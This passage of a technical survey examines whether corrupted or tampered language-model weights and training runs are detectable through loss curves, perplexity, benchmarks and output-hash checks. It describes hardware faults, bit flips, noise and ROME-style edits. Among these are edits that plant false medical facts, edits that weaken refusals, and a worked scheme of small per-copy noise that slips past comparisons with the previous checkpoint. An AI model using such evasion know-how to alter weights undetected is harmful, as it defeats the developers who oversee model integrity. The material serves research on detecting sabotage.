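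### What happened to the models' answers

Ma and colleagues also used the faulty machines to fine-tune a finished model, Mistral 7B, which means they trained it further on a narrower task, one of six sets of multiple-choice questions. Of the 90 resulting models, 28 gave exactly the same answers as the model fine-tuned on the healthy machine. Another 60 gave some different answers but had similar accuracy, from 2.8 percentage points below that model to 4.1 points above it.

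To judge whether the changed answers meant anything, they fine-tuned another model on a healthy machine with the training examples in a different order. On MathQA, a set of math problems, reordering changed 57% of the answers, while the faults changed at most 42%. They report that faults generally changed no more answers than reordering did, which is true of the surviving models on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, ScienceQA, models from six machines exceeded the 14.6% that reordering produced, and one reached 21.5%, although none of them scored below the healthy model. A single reordered run is also weak evidence of how many answers normally change.

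Two untampered training runs may disagree on more than half the questions, so changed answers are weak evidence that a checkpoint was altered when the reference comes from a separate run.

The remaining two models, both from Node 6, scored zero. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning and the model had no time to recover. It had scored 56% before fine-tuning, and the model fine-tuned on the healthy machine reached 91%. Guessing would have scored above zero, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. The models from Nodes 4 and 7 had loss spikes in the middle of the same task, but they recovered and finished at about 90%. Any benchmark or a look at the loss curve would have exposed the ruined model.

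These experiments trained each model entirely on one faulty machine, which should make the effects more visible than in a large run where one machine among thousands is faulty. But 2,500 steps is a short run, and Ma and colleagues think longer training or a larger model might have produced spikes in pre-training as well.

### Why the same fault can be visible or invisible

The Amazon researchers in this group, Pei, Lausen and Karypis, followed up with 12 faulty machines and a smaller model in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (2025). They varied how stable the training was, mainly through the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. At a low learning rate, the healthy machine finished with a loss of 2.6745 and the worst faulty one with 2.6790, a difference of about 0.45% in perplexity. Some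 faulty machines did better than the healthy one.

With a learning rate ten times higher, the healthy machine finished with a lower loss of 2.6133. The faulty machines had severe spikes, and training on one of them broke down completely. But when Pei and colleagues started the faulty machines from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, at the same high learning rate, the worst final loss was only 0.05% above the healthy one. Training was much more vulnerable to corruption in the early steps, when the learning rate is still rising.

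In another experiment, the loss was steady on the healthy machine but spiked badly on many of the faulty ones, so the spikes did indicate faults. It therefore seems unlikely that corruption becomes visible in the loss curve above some fixed amount. A developer with very stable training has fewer harmless spikes to explain, but the loss may also react less when something is wrong.

### Flipping chosen bits

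Researchers cannot choose where a faulty machine fails. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) therefore injected faults by flipping chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. They trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps. Ten fault-free runs from different random starting weights ended with an evaluation loss of 4.30 ± 0.006, so a fault had to change the loss by more than 0.006 to stand out.

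The training program stored each of these numbers in 16 bits. One bit holds the sign, seven hold the digits, and eight hold the exponent, which sets the number's scale. Flipping a digit bit changes the number by at most half its value. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 or a much larger number, depending on the bit.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped each bit in turn, in about one training step in ten. Flipping the sign bit, a digit bit or one of the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the evaluation loss. Flipping either of the next two exponent bits, which changes a number by a factor of 256 or 65,536, raised the loss. Flipping any of the top three produced NaN ("not a number"), the code for an invalid result, which is hard to overlook. Errors by a factor of 16 could therefore recur throughout a run without pushing the final loss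 outside its normal range.

They then confined the faults to one group of multiplications at a time. Every run ended with different weights from the fault-free run that had the same starting point, but in most runs the loss stayed close to normal. A larger change in the weights did not always mean a larger loss.

The frequency of the faults strongly affected the final loss, which was 4.30 without faults. For one sensitive group of multiplications, a fault at every step raised it to 7.38, a fault in one step out of ten raised it to 4.77, and a fault in one out of a hundred raised it to 4.33. A fault in one step out of a thousand left it at 4.30. Duration mattered less. A fault halfway through the run left the final loss at 4.30 when it lasted one step and 4.35 when it lasted nine steps in a row.

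The damage can persist when faults recur. In runs of 10,000 steps, with a burst of faults about every hundred steps, a model with 1.3 billion weights ended with a loss of 3.34, compared with 3.26 without faults. Across the three model sizes tested, the faults set training back by the equivalent of 3,000 to 4,000 steps. Altenbernd and colleagues could measure this because they had fault-free runs for comparison. A developer with only the faulty run would see the loss spikes but might not realize that the final loss should have been lower. The researchers note that their fault rates were far higher than those of real hardware.

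### Signals that react more strongly than the loss

Altenbernd and colleagues recorded two other quantities that sometimes revealed a fault much more clearly. The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, was normally about 2, but some faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and $10^{19}$, or to infinity. They also recorded the largest attention logit. Attention logits are the raw scores that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and faults in the operation that computes them produced values from about 3,000 to more than $10^{20}$.

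The researchers consider a sudden jump in the attention logits strong evidence of corruption, because these scores normally change smoothly from step to step. A jump in the gradient norm is weaker evidence because it also happens in healthy training. However, faults in the forward pass did not raise the gradient norm, and the attention logits reacted only to faults in the one operation that computes them.

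Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, can hide the most extreme faults. When the gradient norm exceeds a set limit, clipping usually multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by the norm. If a fault makes the norm infinite, this factor is zero, and the batch contributes nothing to the update. The optimizer continues in the direction of earlier steps, and the loss may hardly change. A developer who logs the norm before clipping would see the infinite value.

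The size of the weight updates was also a useful signal. In the experiments on duration, it jumped immediately after a fault, while the loss rose more gradually. Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that combines this signal with the gradient norm. When they recomputed each step the detector flagged, the final loss returned to its fault-free level.

### Small disturbances with lasting effects

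A spike in the loss can look alarming and leave no lasting damage, while a fault that barely moves the loss can send training off course. Xia and colleagues measured the two effects separately by comparing a faulty run with a clean run at the same steps. If $L_{\text{fault}}(t)$ and $L_{\text{clean}}(t)$ are the losses at step $t$, the maximum deviation is the largest gap at any step from the first fault to the final step $T$, and the final deviation is the gap at the end:

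$$D_{\text{max}} = \max_t \left( L_{\text{fault}}(t) - L_{\text{clean}}(t) \right)$$

$$D_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{fault}}(T) - L_{\text{clean}}(T)$$

Xia and colleagues experimented on two models with about 130 million weights each. In about one step in a hundred, they corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one component, without directly changing the stored weights or the optimizer's state. They divided each deviation in the runs with faults by the largest corresponding difference between clean runs, so a result above 1 meant a deviation larger than any they had seen without faults.

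The effect of a fault depended on which part of the attention computation it corrupted. The model compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token to determine how much weight to give that token when combining the "values", which carry the content. Among faults in the forward pass, those in the queries and keys had the largest effects on the final loss but caused only a modest disturbance at the time. Faults in the values caused a large immediate disturbance that mostly faded.

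Xia and colleagues attribute this to how the errors pass through the model. The model converts the comparison scores into proportions that add up to one, which limits how far a wrong score can distort the output, and later steps dilute the error further. But the model still uses information from the wrong tokens, and this affects the weight updates. The pattern held when they changed the layer, the fault rate and the number of corrupted values. The runs continued for fewer than a thousand steps after the first faults, so the experiments do not establish whether the effects would last through a full training run.

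They also tested a detector that looks for loss spikes, on a model with the Llama 3.2 1B architecture. With 813 faults that each corrupted ten numbers, the final loss was 0.0172 too high and held-out perplexity was 4.04 too high. Switching on the detector left the loss figure unchanged and lowered the perplexity figure only to 4.03. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down. The detector prevented the breakdown, but perplexity still ended 27.6 too high.

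### How much clean runs differ

Among the studies of hardware faults, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) found the largest variation between clean runs, up to 1% in perplexity for GPT-2, or about 0.01 in the loss. The table compares this with the variation in the other experiments.

| Model | What differed between fault-free runs | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 design, 8 billion weights | Nothing, with the order of operations fixed | 0 |
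| NanoChat-GPT, 124 million weights | Nothing intended | 0.0004 at the end, up to 0.0032 at any step |
| SmolLM2, 135 million weights | Nothing intended | 0.0005 at the end, up to 0.0093 at any step |
| Llama design, 60 million weights | Random starting weights | ± 0.006 at the end |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Repeated runs | Up to about 0.01 at the end |

The comparison is rough because the models and lengths of training differ, but it suggests how much a developer gains from an exact reference. In the stable training by Pei and colleagues, the worst faulty machine ended 0.0045 above the healthy one. With exact repetition, that difference must come from the fault. A difference that large would be unremarkable between two of Altenbernd's fault-free runs with different starting weights.

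Temporary disturbances are harder to detect than lasting ones. For SmolLM2, the largest gap between clean runs at any step was about 20 times the largest gap at the end. With hundreds of steps to compare, a few large gaps will occur by chance.

A developer without a second run for comparison has to judge the loss against its recent values. An alteration that slightly slows learning could produce a loss curve that looks like that of an ordinary but slightly less successful run.

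### Spikes without faults or tampering

Ordinary training also produces many loss spikes. *K2-Horizon* counts a spike when the loss exceeds its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. By this measure, pre-training the six models produced 977 spikes in the runs that led to the finished models and another 339 in stretches of training that the developers later discarded. In the first phase of training the largest model, half of the spikes that remained in the final run lasted four steps or fewer, which is too short to trigger the developers' automatic restart because it requires ten high losses in a row.

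The timing of spikes also varies between honest runs, so a late spike is not suspicious in itself. In the team's previous model, K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon runs that kept a constant learning rate, only 43% to 67% came that early. The developers suspect that the constant learning rate explains the difference.

Restarting from a checkpoint does not always show what caused a loss spike. Near step 199,555, the largest K2-Horizon model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same place. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five failed there. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but more spikes followed, and at a later step the system resumed from a single checkpoint more than forty times.

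A passing hardware fault is unlikely to explain the repetition, since it would not be expected to return at the same step. But a tampered checkpoint could produce the same symptoms, because training would fail each time it resumed from the altered file and recover when it resumed from an older one. The developers treated the episode as ordinary instability, and their account gives no reason to doubt this. To rule out an edit to the stored file, they would have needed to compare its hash with one recorded when they saved it.

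Researchers have traced many loss spikes to the training method. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. When gradients stay small, the estimate shrinks, and the updates can become too large for the loss surface and make the loss jump. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) documents several such spikes in a model with 187 million weights at Adam's default setting. Making the estimate adapt faster reduced the spikes.

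Rounding can cause a slower failure. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 404 million weights at different learning rates. Their losses were almost the same for most of the run. Then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise and never recovered, which Chen and colleagues call a "time-bomb" spike. The scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens had been growing throughout, until low-precision arithmetic could no longer represent the differences between them accurately. Computing the final layer at higher precision prevented the failure. Someone looking for sabotage could easily think such a collapse was deliberate.

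Some spikes appear to come from particular batches of text, but removing those batches may not help. In experiments on shorter spikes, Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that triggered them and reset the optimizer to its earlier state, but this only postponed the next spike. They conclude that, in addition to any effect of the data, the weights or the optimizer's state had become unstable.

The gradient norm does not clearly separate these cases either. In K2-Horizon's largest model, it helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and the developers think the rise in the norm may be part of the spike itself. An extreme value such as $10^{19}$ would still deserve investigation. So would a spike that disappears when the developer repeats exactly the same steps on another machine, because neither the data nor the training method would then explain it.

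### Altered weights with unchanged performance

If a fault changes the weights but the model performs as well as before, it is debatable whether the loss curve should have shown the fault. A developer who wants to know whether the model is damaged can reasonably say it need not have, since training on the same examples in a different order also changes the weights and answers, and nobody considers the resulting model corrupt. In most of the fine-tuning runs on faulty machines, the faults did no more harm than reordering the examples would.

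Perplexity alone cannot establish that performance is unchanged. Tyagi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models 7,664 times while simulating a permanent defect in one of 16 processors. They based the errors on simulations of a real NVIDIA chip design. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with perplexity within 1% of normal. In the runs they classify as "gradual drift", the loss curve looked the same as in a fault-free run, but the weights moved away from those of the fault-free run.

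They then tested some of the larger GPT-2 models on two benchmarks, one on filling in missing words from children's books and the other on working out what a pronoun refers to. Models from the gradual-drift group scored lower than fault-free ones on both, despite their normal perplexity. So did models whose loss had spiked and recovered. These results suggest damage that didn't show up in perplexity, although the pronoun test has fewer than 300 questions, so a difference of a few points on it could be chance.

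In these experiments, the weights drifted from what the training program should have produced while the loss curve looked normal. For a developer who wants to know whether anyone has altered the weights, that drift is a missed detection even if the model works perfectly. An accidental error pushes the weights in no particular direction, which may be why it so often does little harm. An attacker would choose the direction, and the developer could not tell the two cases apart from a normal loss curve.

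Treating all drift as suspicious would not work in ordinary training, because rounding differences can also make two untampered runs diverge. Without the exact repetition that Ma and colleagues arranged, the weights from two runs would differ whether or not anyone had interfered.

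## Experiments with noise and bit flips in stored weights

Later training steps can undo some of the damage when a fault corrupts weights during training, but nothing repairs the checkpoint of a finished model after someone edits it. Banerjee and Aarne left open how much random noise it takes to raise the loss visibly. Other researchers have measured the effects of damaged weights by adding noise to every weight or by flipping individual bits, the zeros and ones that store each number.

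### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, which has the same layout as the 16-bit numbers in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments. Let $s$ be the sign bit, $e$ the exponent (0 to 255) and $f$ the digits, or fraction (0 to 127). Apart from special cases at the two extremes of the exponent, the weight is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{128}\right)$$

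For example, if $s = 0$, $e = 121$ and $f = 32$, the weight is $2^{-6} \times 1.25$, or about 0.0195. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes it.

| Bit flipped | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0197 | Rises by 0.6% |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0273 | Rises by 40% |
| Sign bit | −0.0195 | Changes sign |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0098 | Halves |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.3125 | Grows 16 times |
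| Highest exponent bit | $6.6 \times 10^{36}$ | Grows $2^{128}$ times |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$. This bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical language model. Flipping it almost always produces a number so large that anything the model adds to it makes little difference. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026), a paper on faults during computation, gives the same ranking of bits, with exponent flips catastrophic, sign flips moderate, and fraction flips mostly harmless.

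Compressed models often store each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale that many weights share. Flipping one bit of that number changes the weight by at most about the size of the largest weight with the same scale, but a flip in the shared data can alter many weights at once. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one selected flip changed a single weight in an uncompressed model and 70 weights in AWQ, a common compressed format. In the paper's simulations of two other formats, one flip changed 7.3 million weights in one and 16.8 million in the other.

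### Single flips in image classifiers

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) published an early systematic study of single bit flips, *Terminal Brain Damage*. They were concerned about Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses certain rows of a computer's memory until bits in a neighboring row flip. An attacker can use Rowhammer to alter a model after the developer has checked the file and loaded it into memory.

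They flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights and measured accuracy after each flip. If accuracy is $A_0$ before the flip and $A_1$ after it, the relative accuracy drop is

$$\text{RAD} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

Hong and colleagues counted a bit flip as harmful if it reduced a model's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, for example from 80% to below 72%. In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the weights had at least one harmful bit. In the other model, which used a different activation function, the share was 99%. Every model had at least one bit whose flip removed more than 90% of the model's accuracy. They tested every possible flip in the eight smallest models and estimated the shares for the larger ones from samples.

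Although about half the weights had a harmful bit, a random flip was unlikely to hit one. Nearly all the harmful bits were in the exponent, and most were its highest bit. In VGG16, a large classifier, flipping that bit was harmful in 42% of the sampled weights. Since each weight has 32 bits, Hong and colleagues estimate that about 1.3% of random flips in VGG16 would be harmful, assuming no other bits matter. An accuracy test that raises an alarm at a 10% relative drop would miss nearly all the other flips.

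### Chosen and random flips in language models

An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can destroy a language model with very few flips. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, tested three models on 50 math problems. Two chosen sign flips cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights, from 78% to 0%. Qwen3-4B lost 95% of its accuracy after four flips, and Nemotron Nano 8B lost all of it after 17. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one chosen weight reduced each of the three to 0%. The damaged Qwen3-30B-A3B kept repeating one sentence, so anyone reading its answers would notice the damage.

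Random sign flips did far less damage. Nemotron Nano fell from 94% to 92% after 100 flips, Qwen3-4B from 86% to 80% after 100, and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 78% to 70% after 27. On a 50-problem test, these drops amount to one, three and four answers. Even if only four answers changed in the largest drop, all from right to wrong, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so the test is too small to show whether random flips harmed the models at all.

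In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) used far more questions. They tested three models on 13 tasks, flipping one random bit in one weight in each trial. Accuracy averaged over the models fell by at most 1.9 points on the multiple-choice tasks and 5.0 points on a programming task.

Each trial had a different flip, so these averages don't describe a typical altered checkpoint. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models, averaged 65.5% across the tasks without flips and 64.0% with them. That loss would result if about one flip in forty ruined the answer and the others had no effect. In a related experiment with faults in the model's computations, Huang and colleagues found that flips of the highest exponent bit lowered Phi's accuracy from 84% to 63% on one task, while accuracy stayed above 80% for every other bit. A developer testing one altered copy would therefore be more likely to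 see severe damage or almost none than a loss of a point or two.

They also rank the number formats by how well models recover from flips. Models stored as whole numbers recover best, followed by those in float16 (a 16-bit format with a smaller exponent than bfloat16) and 32-bit numbers, and those in bfloat16 recover worst. A fragile format makes sabotage easier but also makes accidental or careless damage more obvious.

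Perplexity can stay close to normal after large numbers of random bit flips. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped three bits in every ten thousand, or roughly 200,000 per trial, in OPT-125M, a small model stored as 8-bit integers. Perplexity stayed near its usual value in most of the 500 trials, but exceeded 100 in 26 and reached 6,442 in the worst. Liu and Chen traced some of the failures to single flips that could reproduce the collapse on their own.

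So the number of altered bits is a poor guide to whether a test will detect the change. But at much higher error rates, the outcome no longer depends on chance. *SANAI* (2026), which tests a method of protecting weights, injected random errors into up to several percent of all bits. At every nonzero error rate, the unprotected language models scored no better than guessing, with perplexities from about 100 up to a cap of one million.

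### Scores at increasing levels of noise

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest measurements of how much noise a benchmark can miss, in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They added a random number to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and gradually increased the noise. The table gives the model's scores on the HumanEval programming problems at each noise level, measured as the standard deviation of the added numbers. For comparison, the weight in the bfloat16 example was about 0.02.

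| Noise level | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 89% |
| 0.002 | 86% |
| 0.003 | 80% |
| 0.0035 | 74% |
| 0.004 | 74% |
| 0.005 | 45% |
| 0.0055 | 11% |
| 0.006 | 0% |

Noise of 0.001 changed essentially every weight without lowering the HumanEval score. Noise of 0.003 lowered it by 8 points. Two separate HumanEval scores would have to differ by about 11 points to rule out chance, but a paired test with repeated answers could detect the smaller drop. At 0.0055, less than twice as much noise, the model could hardly program.

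Some abilities decline at lower noise levels than others. At a noise level of 0.0015, HumanEval scores had dropped by 2 points, while scores on MMLU and GSM8K, the academic and math benchmarks, were unchanged. Chen and colleagues also report that easier tasks tend to tolerate more noise than harder ones, so a developer looking for slight damage should include difficult tasks.

The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 tolerated nearly twice as much noise as the 7-billion-weight version before its scores collapsed. If this trend continues with size, benchmarks will miss more noise in today's largest models than the table suggests.

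The figures apply only to random noise. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging change of a given overall size and found that even a very small one destroyed all the abilities they tested. There is therefore no single amount of alteration at which damage becomes visible, because a checkpoint with normal scores and a useless one can differ from the original by the same amount.

### Collapse, moderate loss and damage too small to measure

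These results support Banerjee and Aarne's claim when an attacker adds a lot of noise. Once a model has collapsed, perplexity, any reasonable benchmark or a glance at a few answers will reveal it. With less noise, whether the developer notices the damage depends on the test.

Perplexity usually changes before benchmark scores do, because it reflects shifts in probability too small to change the model's answers. When Chen and colleagues measured likelihoods instead of right and wrong answers, performance worsened smoothly as the noise increased, without the flat stretch at the start. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on locating flipped bits, similarly describes the loss on the correct answer as a finer measure of damage than accuracy.

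Perplexity also distinguishes degrees of severe damage better than accuracy does. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested single flips in three language models, with the altered weights stored as 8-bit integers. They took 64 flips from each of five methods designed to find damaging bits. In Llama-2-7B, 61 of the 64 flips from one method raised perplexity from 8.4 to over 1,000, but 63 of the 64 lowered accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions by less than half. The model scored 47% before the flips, and guessing gives 25%, so even a complete loss of ability would lower its score by slightly less than half.

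Most of the bit flips tested in another model, Gemma-2-2B, were hard to detect. Of 320 flips that the five methods had picked as damaging, 315 lowered its accuracy by less than 10%.

A model can also score normally when its answers have changed in a way that is easy to see. Using another of the methods, Wang and colleagues found at least 14 flips that reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy by less than 10% but made it give the same answer to more than half the MMLU questions, usually "A". A developer would easily notice this by counting how often the model chose each letter. Perplexity stayed below 100 for nearly all the flips from that method, but that range is too wide to show whether perplexity changed.

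Perplexity does not always rise before benchmark scores fall. In the fault experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, some models with normal perplexity scored lower than fault-free ones on two benchmarks. Long answers may also be more sensitive than perplexity to certain kinds of damage, because a model builds on its earlier mistakes. Galil and colleagues suggest this as one reason random sign flips seemed to affect language models more than image classifiers.

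Some damage falls below both measures and is too small for the developer's tests to distinguish from ordinary variation. How much damage goes unnoticed depends on what the developer compares the model against. Chen and colleagues found that even with random sampling turned off, noise could change the wording of a model's answers while the final answers stayed correct. A developer with the original checkpoint and an exactly repeatable setup would notice this change even though the scores matched.

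### Checking raw outputs with LM-Fix

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on this principle. Before deployment, it runs the clean model on a fixed piece of text and saves the raw numbers the model produces just before choosing the next token. Later it runs the same text again and reports that the model has changed if any of the numbers differ, so it does not need to judge whether the model's answers are good.

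The experiment tested ten models by flipping random bits one at a time, with 500,000 trials per model. The table gives the range across the models. The extra running time is based on a check after every user request, with answers of up to 200 tokens.

| Length of the test text | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66% to 97% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
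| 100 tokens | 85% to 99.7% | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| 200 tokens | 91% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 29% |

The paper's summary gives a detection rate above 94%, but with 200 tokens the rate was slightly lower than that for five of the ten models. With several flips at once, detection approached 100%. Tahmasivand and colleagues also tried two published attacks that use 5 to 25 chosen flips to make a model answer harmful requests, and the detector caught every version they tested. Those attacks change a particular behavior and may not lower benchmark scores, so catching them is an advantage over measuring general performance.

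The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits of the weights and did not meaningfully change perplexity. The researchers call these flips safe. That seems reasonable for isolated random flips, but normal perplexity would not show that a deliberate combination of small changes was harmless.

The detection rates are impressive for a test that runs a few hundred tokens through the model, but they depend on repeating the calculation exactly. After a software update or a change of processor, the developer might have to make a new reference from weights known to be clean. The method also doesn't help compare successive checkpoints from a training run, because every training step legitimately changes the raw outputs.

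LM-Fix is more useful for a model running in memory than for a file in storage. A hash check is enough for the stored file, but Rowhammer or a hardware fault could alter the weights in memory after that check. LM-Fix also tests the calculation itself, so it can catch some faults that leave the stored weights unchanged.

### Could small losses add up?

A saboteur gains little from a single change that is too small to measure. If a finished model loses a point on its benchmarks, users probably won't notice. If the change is made during training, later steps may repair the damage. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, the rarest faults left the final loss unchanged.

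A small excess in loss can take many training steps to make up, because the loss falls slowly late in training. In the same group's longer runs, an excess of 0.08 set training back by thousands of steps. A saboteur who wants to slow a competitor could therefore benefit from damage that looks minor on a chart, but would probably have to keep causing it.

That might work if the developer compares each checkpoint only with the previous one. None of these studies tested such an attack on a series of checkpoints, so the following example is an extrapolation. Suppose a finished model is copied and converted many times, and an attacker adds fresh noise of 0.001 in each round. Independent random noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the total after 12 rounds is about 0.0035. Based on the measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, that would lower the HumanEval score from 88% to 74%, an average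 loss of just over one point per round, or about two of the 164 problems.

A developer who compared the twelfth copy with the original would see a 14-point drop, which is large enough to detect even with two separate HumanEval scores, but would probably see nothing unusual if they compared it only with the eleventh. If the attacker continued, the score would fall from 45% to about 11% between rounds 25 and 30, or roughly 7 points per round, and comparisons with the previous copy would start to show the drop.

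For a finished model, a fixed reference prevents later changes from becoming part of the baseline. LM-Fix saves its reference once, at deployment. With ordinary benchmarks, the developer can keep the original checkpoint's answers and compare every later copy with them.

During training, an old checkpoint is a poor reference because the model is supposed to improve. Tampering that cancels only part of each improvement would be detectable only by comparison with a reliable forecast of the loss or a separate clean run. The attacker also depends on the developer reloading the altered checkpoint, because otherwise it doesn't affect the run. Large runs do reload checkpoints, as K2-Horizon did in its repeated restarts, but a hash check before each restart would expose an edit made after saving.

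## Experiments with narrow edits and backdoors

Random noise and bit flips damage whatever they hit. An attacker with a particular goal can instead look for a change that produces the wanted behavior and leaves the model's other answers unchanged. Researchers have made many such changes, and most ran at least one ordinary test before and after.

The simplest targeted changes make the model misbehave for anyone who raises the chosen subject, without a trigger, so a test that covers the subject may reveal the change.

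### Planting false medical facts

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with six billion weights. They changed part of one layer, 1.1% of the weights, to make the model complete a medical statement falsely. One edited model gave low blood sugar as the condition that insulin treats, although insulin lowers blood sugar. They tested 1,038 facts, planting one false fact at a time.

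GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the false completion than to the true one in 2.41% of cases before the edits and 99.7% afterwards. The edits also worked on 95% of reworded prompts, so the model had learned more than one fixed sentence. Perplexity was 7.82 before and after the edits.

Those perplexity figures are rounded, so the loss could have changed by up to about 0.001 without showing in them. In three smaller GPT-2 models, the same kind of edit raised perplexity by 0.01, for example from 18.47 to 18.48. This means the loss rose by about 0.0005, roughly the gap that Xia and colleagues found between fault-free repeats of a training run. Only a developer who could rerun the saved copy under identical conditions would recognize such a small rise as a sign of tampering.

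GPT-J is far weaker than current models, but the result has held up on somewhat newer ones. The journal version of the study, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024), used a new set of 1,025 facts and added Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and the medical model Meditron 7B. It again reports unchanged perplexity.

They also wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam. After they planted these statements in Llama-3 8B, the model gave a different answer to 36% of the questions. Ordinary variation can't explain that change, because when Kübler and colleagues reran an unaltered model of the same size, at most 3% of answers switched between right and wrong. A developer whose benchmarks included this exam would probably have noticed the edits, even with perplexity unchanged.

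The same technique can weaken a model's refusals. It led Llama-3 8B to answer 58% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from 2%. Such a change might well not show up in perplexity or math scores, but it would show up in a safety test. So how narrow an edit looks depends partly on which tests the developer runs.

### Steady benchmarks and disturbed answers

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, combined general benchmarks with a check on individual answers. They planted false, biased and unsafe statements in several models with seven or eight billion weights. One of their methods was ROME, a 2022 editing technique on which Han and colleagues based their own method. The table gives Llama-3 8B's scores in percent, and the scores after editing are averages over five edits.

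| Benchmark | Before | After false statements | After biased statements | After unsafe statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.2 | 61.1 | 62.0 | 61.8 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 33.0 | 31.9 | 35.9 | 33.5 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2 | 83.9 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

The largest drop is 1.3 points. With 1,000 questions and 4% disagreement between the two copies, a paired test reliably detects only drops of 1.8 points or more, so it would often miss this one. The math scores are weak evidence because 99.6% looks too high for this model even before editing.

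Mao and colleagues also asked questions whose answers the edits should not have changed. After ROME edits, only 42% of Llama-3's answers to these questions stayed the same, along with 41% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 50% of Mistral-7B's. These questions were probably closer in subject to the edited facts than the general benchmarks were, which would explain why the benchmark scores hardly changed. If so, planting a fact changes many more answers than the attacker intended, and a tester who guesses the approximate subject could detect the changes without asking about the exact fact.

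Indirect questions are less useful for finding the planted fact itself. In one test, Llama-3 reproduced every fact planted with ROME when asked directly. But on questions that require several facts in sequence, its final answers agreed with the planted facts only 21% of the time, compared with 16% before the edits.

### Edits that break the whole model

Sometimes an edit meant to change one fact ruins the entire model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to apply each edit in the standard CounterFact collection separately to the original model, then measured perplexity on 50 sentences. GPT-J's perplexity on these sentences was about 50 before editing, but 85 of the edits raised it above 1,000, and the worst raised it to 184,391. Perplexity also exceeded 1,000 after 77 edits to GPT-2 XL and 21 to Llama-2 7B.

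The worst edited model of each type scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions and almost zero at predicting the last word of a passage. One edit that broke GPT-J only added the true fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. For GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, the failures came mostly from edits about a single common word at the start of a sentence.

Perplexity detects this kind of damage very well, but the damage is rare. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) counts 20,877 edits in CounterFact, so about four in a thousand broke GPT-J and one in a thousand broke Llama-2. Yang and colleagues picked one of the other edited Llama-2 models at random, and its perplexity was 37.25, the same as the original model's. They think earlier researchers missed the collapses by testing only samples of edits or reporting averages.

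The usual check on whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same gave misleading results here. One ruined copy of GPT-2 XL, with a perplexity of 6,275, got a perfect score. Another copy scored zero although its perplexity was normal. A few unrelated questions are too small a sample to show whether a model still works.

An attacker can also plant many facts. When Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row to Llama-2, its perplexity rose only from 37.25 to about 37.5, and its scores on six benchmarks each fell by less than 1.5 points. When they instead used the 107 edits that had caused collapses, nearly every method they tried broke the models within 60 edits. Two of the four methods also broke Llama-2 with ordinary edits.

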